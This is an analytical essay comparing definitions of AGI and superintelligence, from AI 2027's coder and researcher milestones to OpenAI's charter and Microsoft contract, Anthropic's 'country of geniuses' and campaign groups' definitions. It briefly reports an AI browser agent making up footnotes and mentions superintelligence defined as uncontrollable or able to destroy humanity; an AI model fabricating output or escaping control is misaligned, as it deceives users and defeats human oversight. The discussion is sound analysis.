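The superhuman coder's definition guarantees only a position below adequacy, because it doesn't require the system to have any ideas of its own. But by the forecasters' expectations, it would narrowly reach parity. With a multiplier of 5, the staff and the AI together make five times as much progress as the staff alone. If the staff left, the company would lose their taste. According to the survey, going from the best researchers' taste to the median researcher's would slow progress by a factor of about 3.25, so an AI with median taste would make about 1.5 times as much progress as the staff alone. A coder with taste at the 25th percentile would have a smaller lead, or none.

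The Automated Coder also isn't guaranteed to rank above the lowest position, and it probably belongs at adequacy. When it first arrives, its coding alone is only as productive as the human coders'. It then reaches parity in research only if its taste is at least as good as the staff's, which the definition doesn't require.

If AI research consists only of coding and research taste, the December version of the superhuman AI researcher reaches parity by definition, because its coding at least equals that of the human staff and its taste is better than theirs. The definition does not require supremacy, since people could still be much faster at a few coding tasks, as in the example with ten parts. In practice, an AI system with the taste of the very best researchers would probably already be far better than human coders.

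The April version almost certainly belongs at supremacy. An agent that works 30 times as fast as the best researcher could do a month of that researcher's work in the day it spends waiting for a person's answer. A few people might still have useful ideas, but consulting them would usually slow the research down. The same is true of the April version of the superintelligent AI researcher. The December version doesn't have to be as fast, but its much better judgment should also put it at supremacy.

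Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI probably belongs at parity or supremacy, because it should match the top experts in AI research, among other fields. The compute condition is unlikely to change this, since a few thousand AI researchers are a tiny share of the remote workforce. But the precise definition exempts 5% of remote jobs, which could include AI research. The December definition of superintelligence has the same exemption, so it doesn't strictly guarantee any ability at AI research. Still, it would be strange if a system far better than the best humans at 95% of remote jobs couldn't do the AI research that produced it, so superintelligence can be expected to rank at supremacy.

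## AGI in the OpenAI charter

OpenAI's charter, from April 2018, defines AGI in eleven words: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is less specific than *AI 2027*, which states how fast, numerous and cheap its AI agents must be. Nearly every word of the charter's definition has more than one reasonable reading. AI may already have reached the milestone on some readings, while others would require very capable robots.

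### OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI

OpenAI has not revised the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026. But the company has also described AGI in other ways, without explaining how they relate to the charter.

In 2019, OpenAI wrote that an AGI would be able to master a field "to the world-expert level" and would master more fields than any one person. That is a much higher standard than the charter's if "humans" in the charter means ordinary workers. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The blog Enlightened Spectator found the same phrase in a February 2023 post by Altman. In its counterclaims against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial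 intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans" and didn't specify at what.

These descriptions can give different results. A system could seem smarter than nearly everyone in conversation but be unable to hold down a job because it forgot each day's work by the next morning. It might count as "generally smarter than humans" but would not meet the charter's definition.

Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the charter with Altman's principles of April 2026. The principles don't give a new definition of AGI, so the charter's is still the most specific one that OpenAI applies to its mission. People sometimes use other definitions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave the company's definition as "generally smarter than humans".

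### How much work is "most"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of all occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Counting occupations gives astronomers as much weight as cashiers. Counting hours gives more weight to jobs that many people do, and counting wages gives more weight to well-paid ones. An AI system that could replace programmers, lawyers and financial analysts would cover a larger share of wages than of hours. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests wages or some other measure of value, though wages leave out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children.

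Physical work makes a bigger difference. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI exclude it, but the charter does not. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI system without a body that outperformed people at every one of those jobs would still cover less than half of US jobs and less than half of wages.

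That result depends on counting whole jobs. Nurses write up notes and mechanics order parts, and an AI system could do these tasks without a body. The table shows how much of the work in the remaining jobs an AI system would have to do to pass 50%.

| Measure | Jobs people can do entirely from home | Share of the remaining work needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 37% | 21% |
| Wages | 46% | 7% |

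By wages, for example, the remaining jobs account for 54% of the total, so the system needs another 4 percentage points to reach half. That is about 7% of the work in those jobs, assuming each hour of a job is worth the same. Many nurses and shop managers probably spend more than 7% of their time on paperwork. So a system that could do all remote work would probably qualify if the definition counts tasks by wages, but not if it counts whole jobs. The standard would be harder to meet worldwide, because Dingel and Neiman found that poorer countries have fewer jobs that people can do from home.

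A reader could also take "work" to mean only remote work, as many later definitions do. The system would then have to outperform people at just over half of remote work, or roughly 19% of US jobs and 23% of wages. That is less than half of what the definition requires if "work" includes physical work.

Whether AI meets the definition also depends on which year's work counts. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and machines now outperform people at much of that work. By the standard of 1800, farm machines might come close to qualifying as AGI if they didn't need drivers. If the standard is instead whatever work people are doing at the time, AI might never qualify, because people would move to other jobs as AI took over theirs, and the work AI did better might never account for half of the wages people were still earning. A fixed list, such as the jobs that existed in 2018, would be more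 useful for deciding whether AI has met the definition.

### What it takes to outperform humans

To "outperform" people could mean to do work better, faster or more cheaply than they do. If an AI translation is slightly worse than a professional's but costs 1% as much, most customers may prefer it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, who used the term AGI long before companies took it up. He found that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. Astra outperforms Goertzel at those tasks if speed counts, but perhaps not if only quality does.

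The definition doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform, either. An AI system that was better than 80% of accountants would outperform the typical accountant but not the best. OpenAI's 2019 description suggests a comparison with world experts. Morris and colleagues likewise matched the charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the charter's wording doesn't require that level. The typical worker is a more natural comparison for a definition about economic value, since an employer deciding whether to use AI compares it with the people the company could hire.

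### One system or several

Because the charter uses the plural "systems", its definition of AGI could include a collection of specialists. If 500 AI systems were each better than people at one occupation and useless at everything else, together they could outperform people at most work, though none of them would be general.

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft has nearly the same definition in the singular. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The 500 specialists would meet that definition only if someone combined them into one product that sent each request to the right specialist. The company probably had a single general system in mind, since its 2019 description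 of a world-class expert in many fields also refers to one system.

The words "highly autonomous" exclude systems that need constant direction, even if their work is excellent, but don't specify how much direction is too much. An agent that reports to a manager once a week would surely qualify, and one that needs help every ten minutes would not. It's unclear whether an agent that needs an hour of a person's time each day would qualify.

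### Able to do the work, or doing it

"Outperform" could describe what AI systems can do or what they already do in the economy. The two could be years apart, because companies are slow to reorganize and some work legally requires a licensed person.

The rest of the charter fits the first reading better. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over "AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit, which implies that AGI could exist before people used it widely. The phrase "with the ability to outperform humans" in the court filing also supports this reading.

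However, ability is hard to judge without looking at use. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) noted that AI models had matched industry experts on a benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects remained small. Slow adoption could explain this, but Epoch AI put more weight on the difference between the benchmark and real jobs. Tests that researchers can run quickly and repeatedly tend to consist of tidy tasks with a clear end, and real jobs are messier. If this is the main reason, the small effects showed that AI was less able to do the jobs than its scores suggested.

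### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence.

The charter's wording gives Ball's claim some support, though Ball may have had other reasons for making it. "Most" allows for many failures, and "humans" may mean typical workers. Cotra also agreed that AI agents had surpassed human experts on tasks they could complete in one attempt.

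Cotra first argued that Opus 4.5 couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. This is better evidence that Opus 4.5 doesn't meet the definition Cotra quotes from Wikipedia, which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", than that it doesn't meet OpenAI's. A system could fail to run a vending machine at a profit and still be better than people at most work.

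Cotra's other argument is stronger. AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and Cotra doubted that a better prompt or workflow would be enough to fix this. Nearly every job requires these abilities. For example, a consultant has to remember what a client disliked about the last report, and a new employee has to improve to keep the job. A weakness in either ability could therefore count against AI in most jobs, even if it could do most of the separate tasks.

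A small test by Epoch AI illustrates the difference. A staff member asked Opus 4.5 to write an article for the organization's newsletter and supplied the topic and data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the staff member would rather have started again. The next task was to copy a finished article from one website to another, which usually took the staff member only about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled with it, and ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The test covered one person's job, with less than an hour's effort per task, so it is weak evidence about the whole economy, but the tasks were ordinary parts of an office job.

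Cotra was probably right that Opus 4.5 did not meet the definition. Ball's claim is easiest to defend if "work" means separate, clearly specified tasks, but employers mostly pay people to do whole jobs.

The argument continued with newer models. *AGI is here*, a post from February 2026, claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was AGI because it could do what the post's author would have expected of AGI in 2018, such as reason, plan and achieve goals. A system could do all of that without outperforming people at most paid work. In response to similar claims, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all people at others. Such AI does not meet definitions that require it to match people at everything, but the charter only requires it to outperform them at most work, which allows for some weaknesses. Cotra did not think the question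 was worth arguing about much, because the term "practically begs to be watered down".

### The contract with Microsoft

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so billions of dollars could have depended on how AGI was defined. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable, because nobody could be sure what counted as AGI or whether OpenAI had achieved it.

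The companies apparently tried to make the definition more concrete in 2023. The Information reported that under that year's agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the requirement about work, so a system would have to meet both. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

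A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on much more than capability. If several developers built equally good AI and cut their prices to compete, they might all earn less than $100 billion, however much work their systems could do. The wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have argued over a forecast of future earnings.

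In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft stated in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that removed most or all of the contractual consequences of declaring AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
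| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap |
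| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | Ended |

Under the October terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to object, which is presumably why they wanted outside experts. The April terms removed most of that conflict, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. At the launch of Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days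 earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

In early 2026, before the terms changed, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel for review. Brockman's remark did not need that review, and he did not tie it to the charter's definition, so it is little evidence that Astra met that definition.

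The term could still matter for OpenAI's charter commitment to stop competing with and start helping a project that comes close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI has already built AGI, no other project can meet that condition.

### The charter's AGI on the research scale

The charter's definition does not guarantee AGI any particular position on the research scale, because AI research is a small part of the economy. Even if a million people did it, they would be less than 0.1% of the world's workers. An AI system could outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be useless for AI research. AGI's likely position on the scale therefore depends on how demanding the rest of the definition is.

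| Reading of the definition | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Cheaper than typical workers, at acceptable quality, for just over half of remote tasks | Below adequacy |
| Better and cheaper than typical workers in nearly all remote jobs | Adequacy or parity |
| Better than top experts in most jobs, including physical ones | Parity or supremacy |
| Already doing most of the world's paid work, including physical work | Supremacy |

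A system could meet the first reading by handling customer service, bookkeeping and routine programming, none of which requires research taste. The second reading probably includes AI research, so it would rank about level with OpenAI's automated AI researcher.

The last two readings rank high mainly because people expect AI to master AI research before physical work. AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research early, and that research doesn't require robots. By the time machines outperformed expert electricians and surgeons, AI would probably have been doing most AI research for some time. A breakthrough in robotics could change this ranking.

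Brockman evidently does not have the last two readings in mind. Astra works only in software, so anyone who thinks it might be AGI must be excluding physical work or giving it little weight. Under the remaining readings, a company could announce AGI and still depend on its human researchers for nearly all of its progress.

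## Anthropic's "powerful AI", the country of geniuses in a datacenter

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed six properties of powerful AI, which he also called "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". The list is far more detailed than the single sentence in OpenAI's charter and, unlike the charter, covers speed and the number of copies. But it sets two different standards of skill, and later versions change several of its requirements.

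### What the definition requires

| Property | Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, math, engineering and writing | Each copy |
| Remote work | Can do anything a person can do through a computer, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world" | Each copy |
| Autonomy | Completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Each copy |
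| Physical work | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Each copy |
| Speed | Takes in information and acts roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | Each copy |
| Number | Millions of copies can run on the resources that trained the model | The whole |
| Cooperation | Copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do | The whole |

(Amodei lists speed and number as one property.)

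One copy of powerful AI is roughly equivalent to a brilliant person who works remotely, and all the copies together make up what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition requires both high ability and many copies. A model that outdid every Nobel laureate would not qualify if it was so expensive that its developer could run only 500 copies, and neither would a model that could run as five million copies but had the ability of an ordinary professional.

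The comparison with Nobel laureates is loose, since there is no Nobel Prize for math, programming or engineering. A chemistry laureate may be a poor programmer, and a system that programmed better than that chemist would not be impressive. Amodei presumably means to compare the system in each field with someone of Nobel caliber in that field. His examples include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but a system could do both and still be weak at biology.

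It is unclear whether the autonomy requirement refers to human time or the AI's time, as Ryan Greenblatt noted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). If a task that "takes a week" is one that would take a person a week, the requirement is only somewhat harder than the few days in OpenAI's definition of a research intern. If the AI itself works for a week at 50 times human speed, it might do almost a year of human work. Amodei compares the system to a smart employee, which fits the human-time reading slightly better.

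The speed requirement is the easiest to meet. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI systems already worked at about this speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. But these figures measure how fast a system reads and writes, not how fast it finishes a job. If an AI system writes code 50 times as fast as a programmer but needs ten attempts where the programmer needs one, it finishes only five times as fast.

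Physical processes would also limit how fast powerful AI could work. It could direct a biology experiment, but the cells would grow no faster than they do now.

### The versions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House shortened the list to four properties. The system's intellectual abilities must at least match those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. It must also be able to use every interface available to a digital worker, though the submission doesn't specify how well. The submission doesn't require a particular speed or number of copies, so a single, very expensive system could qualify.

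Anthropic probably meant to summarize the definition, not weaken it. The submission refers readers to Amodei's essay and keeps the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which makes little sense if it describes a single copy of the model. Still, an official who read only the submission would have seen a lower standard than the one in the essay.

Anthropic's confidence also varied between documents. The submission says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while Anthropic's web page summarizing it says "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The web page attributes this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

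*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the 2024 definition and adds a thought experiment. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". This is a higher standard than the essay's definition, which doesn't mention statesmen and requires the system only to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, not much more capable. Amodei also writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but he gives the imaginary country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

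*‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune's report on the thought experiment, claims in its headline that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. Amodei did not predict this. He called the analogy imperfect and used it to introduce the risks, so the definition is better without the 50 million figure.

Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discussed the economic effects of powerful AI in terms of a system that could do "most cognitive tasks far better than humans".

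| Version | Required skill | Range of tasks | Copies | Speed compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Above a Nobel laureate; above the most capable humans | Most relevant fields; all remote tasks | Millions | 10 to 100 times |
| White House submission, 2025 | Equal to Nobel laureates | Most disciplines | Not specified | Not specified |
| Thought experiment, January 2026 | Far above any laureate, statesman or technologist | Not specified | 50 million | Ten times, or hundreds |
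| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026 | Far above humans | Most cognitive tasks | Not specified | Not specified |

### Most fields or every remote task

The first row of the table contains two standards because the 2024 definition has two. The definition's first property covers "most relevant fields", which allows weaknesses in the others. The second covers any action or communication a person could carry out remotely, and requires more skill than the most capable humans have.

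Suppose an AI system is better than any laureate or top engineer at science, math and programming, but is a mediocre negotiator and a bad video editor. It has the first property but not the second, because negotiating and video editing are both remote work that many people do better.

Amodei may not have meant to set two standards, since he introduces the second with the word "again", as if repeating the first. Taken literally, the second would be almost impossible to meet, because a system would fail if the best person still outperformed it at a single remote task. A sensible compromise is to require laureate-level ability in most fields of science and engineering, and very good performance at nearly all other remote work. This is an interpretation, however, and the text doesn't rule out the stricter one.

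The difference between the two standards would matter little if AI reached them at about the same time. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were advancing fairly evenly across abilities, so their uneven profile might not matter in the end. Toner's view that AI capabilities are jagged suggests a longer gap. Greenblatt expects a fairly short one. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once AI had fully automated AI research, AI that beats all humans on the job would probably follow within a year. The gap would then be short because AI systems were improving themselves quickly, rather than because their abilities were even to begin with.

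### How many copies, and how fast

"Millions" of copies sounds like far more than *AI 2027* requires. Under its April 2025 definition of a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 researchers must be able to run 30,000 agents on 5% of its compute. At that rate, it could run 600,000 agents on all of its compute, which is less than a third of two million, the lowest plausible reading of "millions".

Most of this difference disappears when both definitions are expressed in copies of a model. Amodei counts copies, whereas one of *AI 2027*'s agents can consist of several. In the *AI 2027* story, 200,000 copies of the first superhuman coder do the work of 50,000 top programmers sped up 30 times, which is four copies per sped-up programmer. At that rate, 600,000 agents would need 2.4 million copies.

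The comparison also depends on the company's size, because *AI 2027*'s requirement grows with the number of staff and Amodei's doesn't. A company of 4,000 researchers would need enough efficiency to run 2.4 million agents on all its compute, or almost ten million copies. But Amodei counts only the resources that trained the model. If these were half of the company's compute, a system that just met *AI 2027*'s requirement at the smaller company could run 1.2 million copies on them, arguably too few to be "millions".

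Later systems in the *AI 2027* forecasts are well within Amodei's range. The last row comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

| System | Number running | Share of compute | Number on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, by definition, at a company of 1,000 researchers | 30,000 agents | 5% | 600,000 agents |
| OpenBrain's AI researchers, June 2027 | 250,000 copies | 6% | About 4.2 million copies |
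| Superintelligent AI, end of 2027 | About 1 million copies | 6% | About 17 million copies |

The speeds are harder to compare. Lifland and Jurkovic require the superhuman coder to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed is for taking in information and acting, so a system in the middle of that range could still be too slow to be a superhuman coder.

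If speed translated fully into finished work, two million copies at ten times human speed would equal 20 million people, and nine million copies at 100 times would equal 900 million. Both could fit the definition, though the second supplies 45 times as much labor. The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's thought experiment would also fall within this range. He has them working ten times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent to 500 million.

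Running enough copies is probably not the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI already had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier suggestion that AGI could amount to perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. These figures could be much lower if the first powerful AI had to think far longer than current systems to reach the required skill. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, hardware for 20 million digital workers would support only 200,000.

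More labor would not speed up science in proportion, either. Amodei guesses that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, a huge increase but much smaller than the growth in the number of biologists.

### Greenblatt's test

Amodei's definition describes the properties of powerful AI, but not what observations would show that it had arrived. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt tried to turn the definition into a falsifiable prediction by working out which kinds of work a system with these properties could take over.

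| Work | What AI must be able to do | Basis in Amodei's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | All or virtually all of it, at least about as fast as human staff would | Inferred from the skill, number and speed of the copies |
| Science | Virtually all the remote work of any one company or laboratory, for most of them in most relevant fields | Amodei mentions directing experiments; replacing a whole laboratory's remote staff is inferred |
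| White-collar work | The vast majority of remote jobs, with enough copies for perhaps more than 25% of such work in the US | Inferred mainly from the skill at all remote tasks; the 25% is a guess |

None of these three requirements appears in the definition. Greenblatt presented them as his own inferences and invited corrections. In his version, the AI could occasionally ask people how to weigh competing priorities, and it would first receive whatever background information a job required. It also would not have to do all the work at once, since there might not be enough chips.

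The inference about science is the best supported. Amodei wrote that powerful AI would "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", which is hard to reconcile with a system that only assists them. The inference about AI research is also reasonable, because programming, math and engineering are among the fields Amodei names. In January 2026 he thought AI might autonomously build its next generation within one to two years, the same range he gave for powerful AI. This shows that he expected the two at around the same time, but not that one requires the other.

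The inference about white-collar work is weaker. It holds if AI must exceed the best people at every remote task. But an AI that only has to outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields might still be unable to do some white-collar jobs, such as selling insurance.

Greenblatt would consider Anthropic's prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do *any* of the three by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year and added two months to be charitable. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and worked out a timeline of what AI would have to achieve along the way.

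Under the test, if AI could do all AI research in July 2027 but couldn't run a biology laboratory's remote work or replace most accountants, the prediction would not be clearly false but would be hard to call true. Greenblatt considers AI research the minimum and the easiest part to judge, at least for people inside the companies. The other two would take longer to settle because AI systems would need time to acquire the knowledge that particular jobs depend on. The prediction also allows for a company keeping its best system to itself, in which case outsiders might have to wait for evidence.

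A forecast by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a reason to doubt either the test or the original date. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark put the chance that AI could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. If powerful AI must be able to do this, the chance of it arriving by 2027 is also at most 30%, yet Anthropic said it expected powerful AI by then. Clark may have become less confident since 2025, when he still supported the early date, or he may think powerful AI could arrive while people still have some part in training its successors. Greenblatt's version is slightly easier than Clark's because it allows occasional questions, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

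### Powerful AI on the research scale

Most broad definitions of AGI could leave out AI research, but Anthropic's can't easily do so because they require the system to excel in fields that include programming or computer science, math, and engineering. Powerful AI should therefore reach at least adequacy on any reasonable reading, but how far above that it ranks depends on the reading.

| Reading | Likely position |
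|---|---|
| The 2025 submission, if the company can afford only a few copies | Adequacy |
| The 2024 definition, with laureate-level skill in most fields | Parity |
| Greenblatt's test | Parity, and close to supremacy |
| The 2024 definition, with more skill than anyone at every remote task | Supremacy |

A few systems with the ability of a Nobel laureate, each able to work alone for weeks, could make some progress in AI research without people, but they might contribute less than a company's whole staff. If there were millions of copies, losing them would almost certainly slow research more than losing the staff would, even if the staff still had better research taste.

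In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by June 2027, but its best human researchers still contribute taste and planning. Research would slow by 50% without those researchers and by 90% without the AI, which makes progress ten times as fast, so the company is at parity but not supremacy. The story's geniuses fall short of Amodei's stricter standard because they are not yet better than the best human researchers even at AI research. The superhuman AI researcher arrives a few months later. Greenblatt places powerful AI above that milestone, about halfway between it and a "superhuman remote worker", so "country of geniuses" can refer to systems either below or above the superhuman AI researcher.

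Greenblatt's own test combines two thresholds. AI meets the first if it makes progress at least as fast as human staff would, which puts it at parity or on the edge of it. The second, "virtually fully" automating the research, is harder to meet. By the standard he used in 2026, it requires that dismissing the staff would slow the company by no more than about 5%.

Choosing experiments is remote work, so on the strictest reading every copy would do it better than any person, and people would mostly get in the way. The main doubt is whether the copies as a group would think about problems in as many different ways as a large staff does, since millions of copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Greenblatt considered whether Amodei's definition requires only individual genius and not this variety. The AI could then do any single job at a company but would still need people to run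 the whole company. He rejected this reading because it doesn't fit the image of a country of geniuses. Amodei's suggestion that groups of copies might be trained for different specialties also counts against it.

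## Superintelligence as campaign groups define it

Unlike most of the plans described so far, campaigns against superintelligence aim to stop anyone from reaching their milestone. The groups agree that superintelligence exceeds human ability, but they disagree about how far it must do so, at how many tasks, and whether it must outdo each person separately or humanity as a whole.

### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

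Most of the definitions resemble the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the term widely known. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...", which excludes narrow systems such as chess programs.

Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Those existing systems include companies and the scientific community, so the standard is far higher than outperforming one person. A *quality superintelligence*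 is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

The three forms would be good at different things. A large group does best on problems that divide into parts, such as testing a million possible drugs, but it may do no better than one of its members on a problem that needs an idea none of them can have. The difference between the forms matters for a ban, because a company could create the first two by running an existing model faster or in more copies, without making the model smarter. It might not matter much in the long run, because Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

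### What the campaigns mean by superintelligence

The one-sentence demand for a prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't define the term, but the accompanying text describes companies' goal of building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has a lower standard, "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks and was mediocre at the rest would meet only the press release's definition. That definition is about as demanding as the Superhuman level in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI.

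"All humans" could mean every person taken individually or everyone working together. The difference matters for tasks like designing a jet engine, which no individual can do alone. An AI system that was better than any single engineer might still do worse than an engine company's whole staff. In chess the two meanings are equivalent, because a crowd of players would do no better against the best programs than a grandmaster would. The individual reading is more natural, since people usually compare a system's performance on a task with the best human performance.

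Some supporters define superintelligence as uncontrollable. In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry calls it "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. The Statement's prohibition can end only once scientists broadly agree that development will be controllable, so under this definition it would be permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, a description that makes sense only if superintelligence might be controllable.

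The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan for preventing superintelligence and later developing advanced AI safely. Its introduction warns that people have no way to control "an entity with greater intelligence than us". This phrase conveys the danger but does not specify which tasks or which people the comparison covers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has used two definitions of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting events or steering them toward a goal. They exclude problems, such as tic-tac-toe, that leave little room to improve on human performance. MIRI's draft international agreement instead defines superintelligence as a system whose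 superhuman cognitive performance would enable it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft agreement's definition depends on whether a system could defeat humanity, rather than whether it outperforms humans at the same tasks. A system could be better than any human at almost everything and still be too slow, or run in too few copies, to defeat the world's governments. A less general system might be able to defeat them by designing a very dangerous virus. The definition suits a treaty about extinction well, but there is no safe way to test whether a system meets it.

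PauseAI, a protest movement, mostly avoids the problem of defining superintelligence. It wants developers to stop training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until they can show that the systems are safe. GPT-4, released in 2023, is not superintelligent, so the demand covers many systems well below superintelligence.

### Aguirre's AGI and superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, set out a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2023; revised 2025). Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* divides general-purpose AI into four levels.

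| Level | Range of tasks | Required skill |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Not specified | Average human level, sometimes higher |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks | Expert level, with significant but limited autonomy |
| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks | At least top-expert level, with full autonomy and efficient learning |
| Superintelligence | All domains | Far beyond human ability, "outperforming collective human expertise" |

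Full AGI is a very high standard. Aguirre points out that no person has this kind of intelligence, and compares it with what "large collections of top human experts would have if combined". He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, including scientists, chief executives and writers, merged into one person who never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

The comparison with a collection of experts is mainly about breadth. Someone with the combined skills of ten surgeons and ten engineers could do any of their jobs, but could not operate on ten patients while designing ten bridges. Likewise, one copy of a full AGI would match the experts' range of skills, but not necessarily their total output. To count as superintelligence, an AI must also outperform the experts' collective expertise.

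Even so, Aguirre's AGI could be harder to build than the superintelligence defined in the press release from the institute he runs. Suppose an AI system outperforms everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and is poor at the other 40%. It would be a superintelligence by the press release's definition, because it outperforms all humans at most tasks, but it wouldn't be a full AGI by Aguirre's. Conversely, a system that only equaled the best expert at every task would be a full AGI but not a superintelligence, because it wouldn't outperform those experts.

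The campaigns' definitions and Aguirre's two highest levels differ most in the comparison human.

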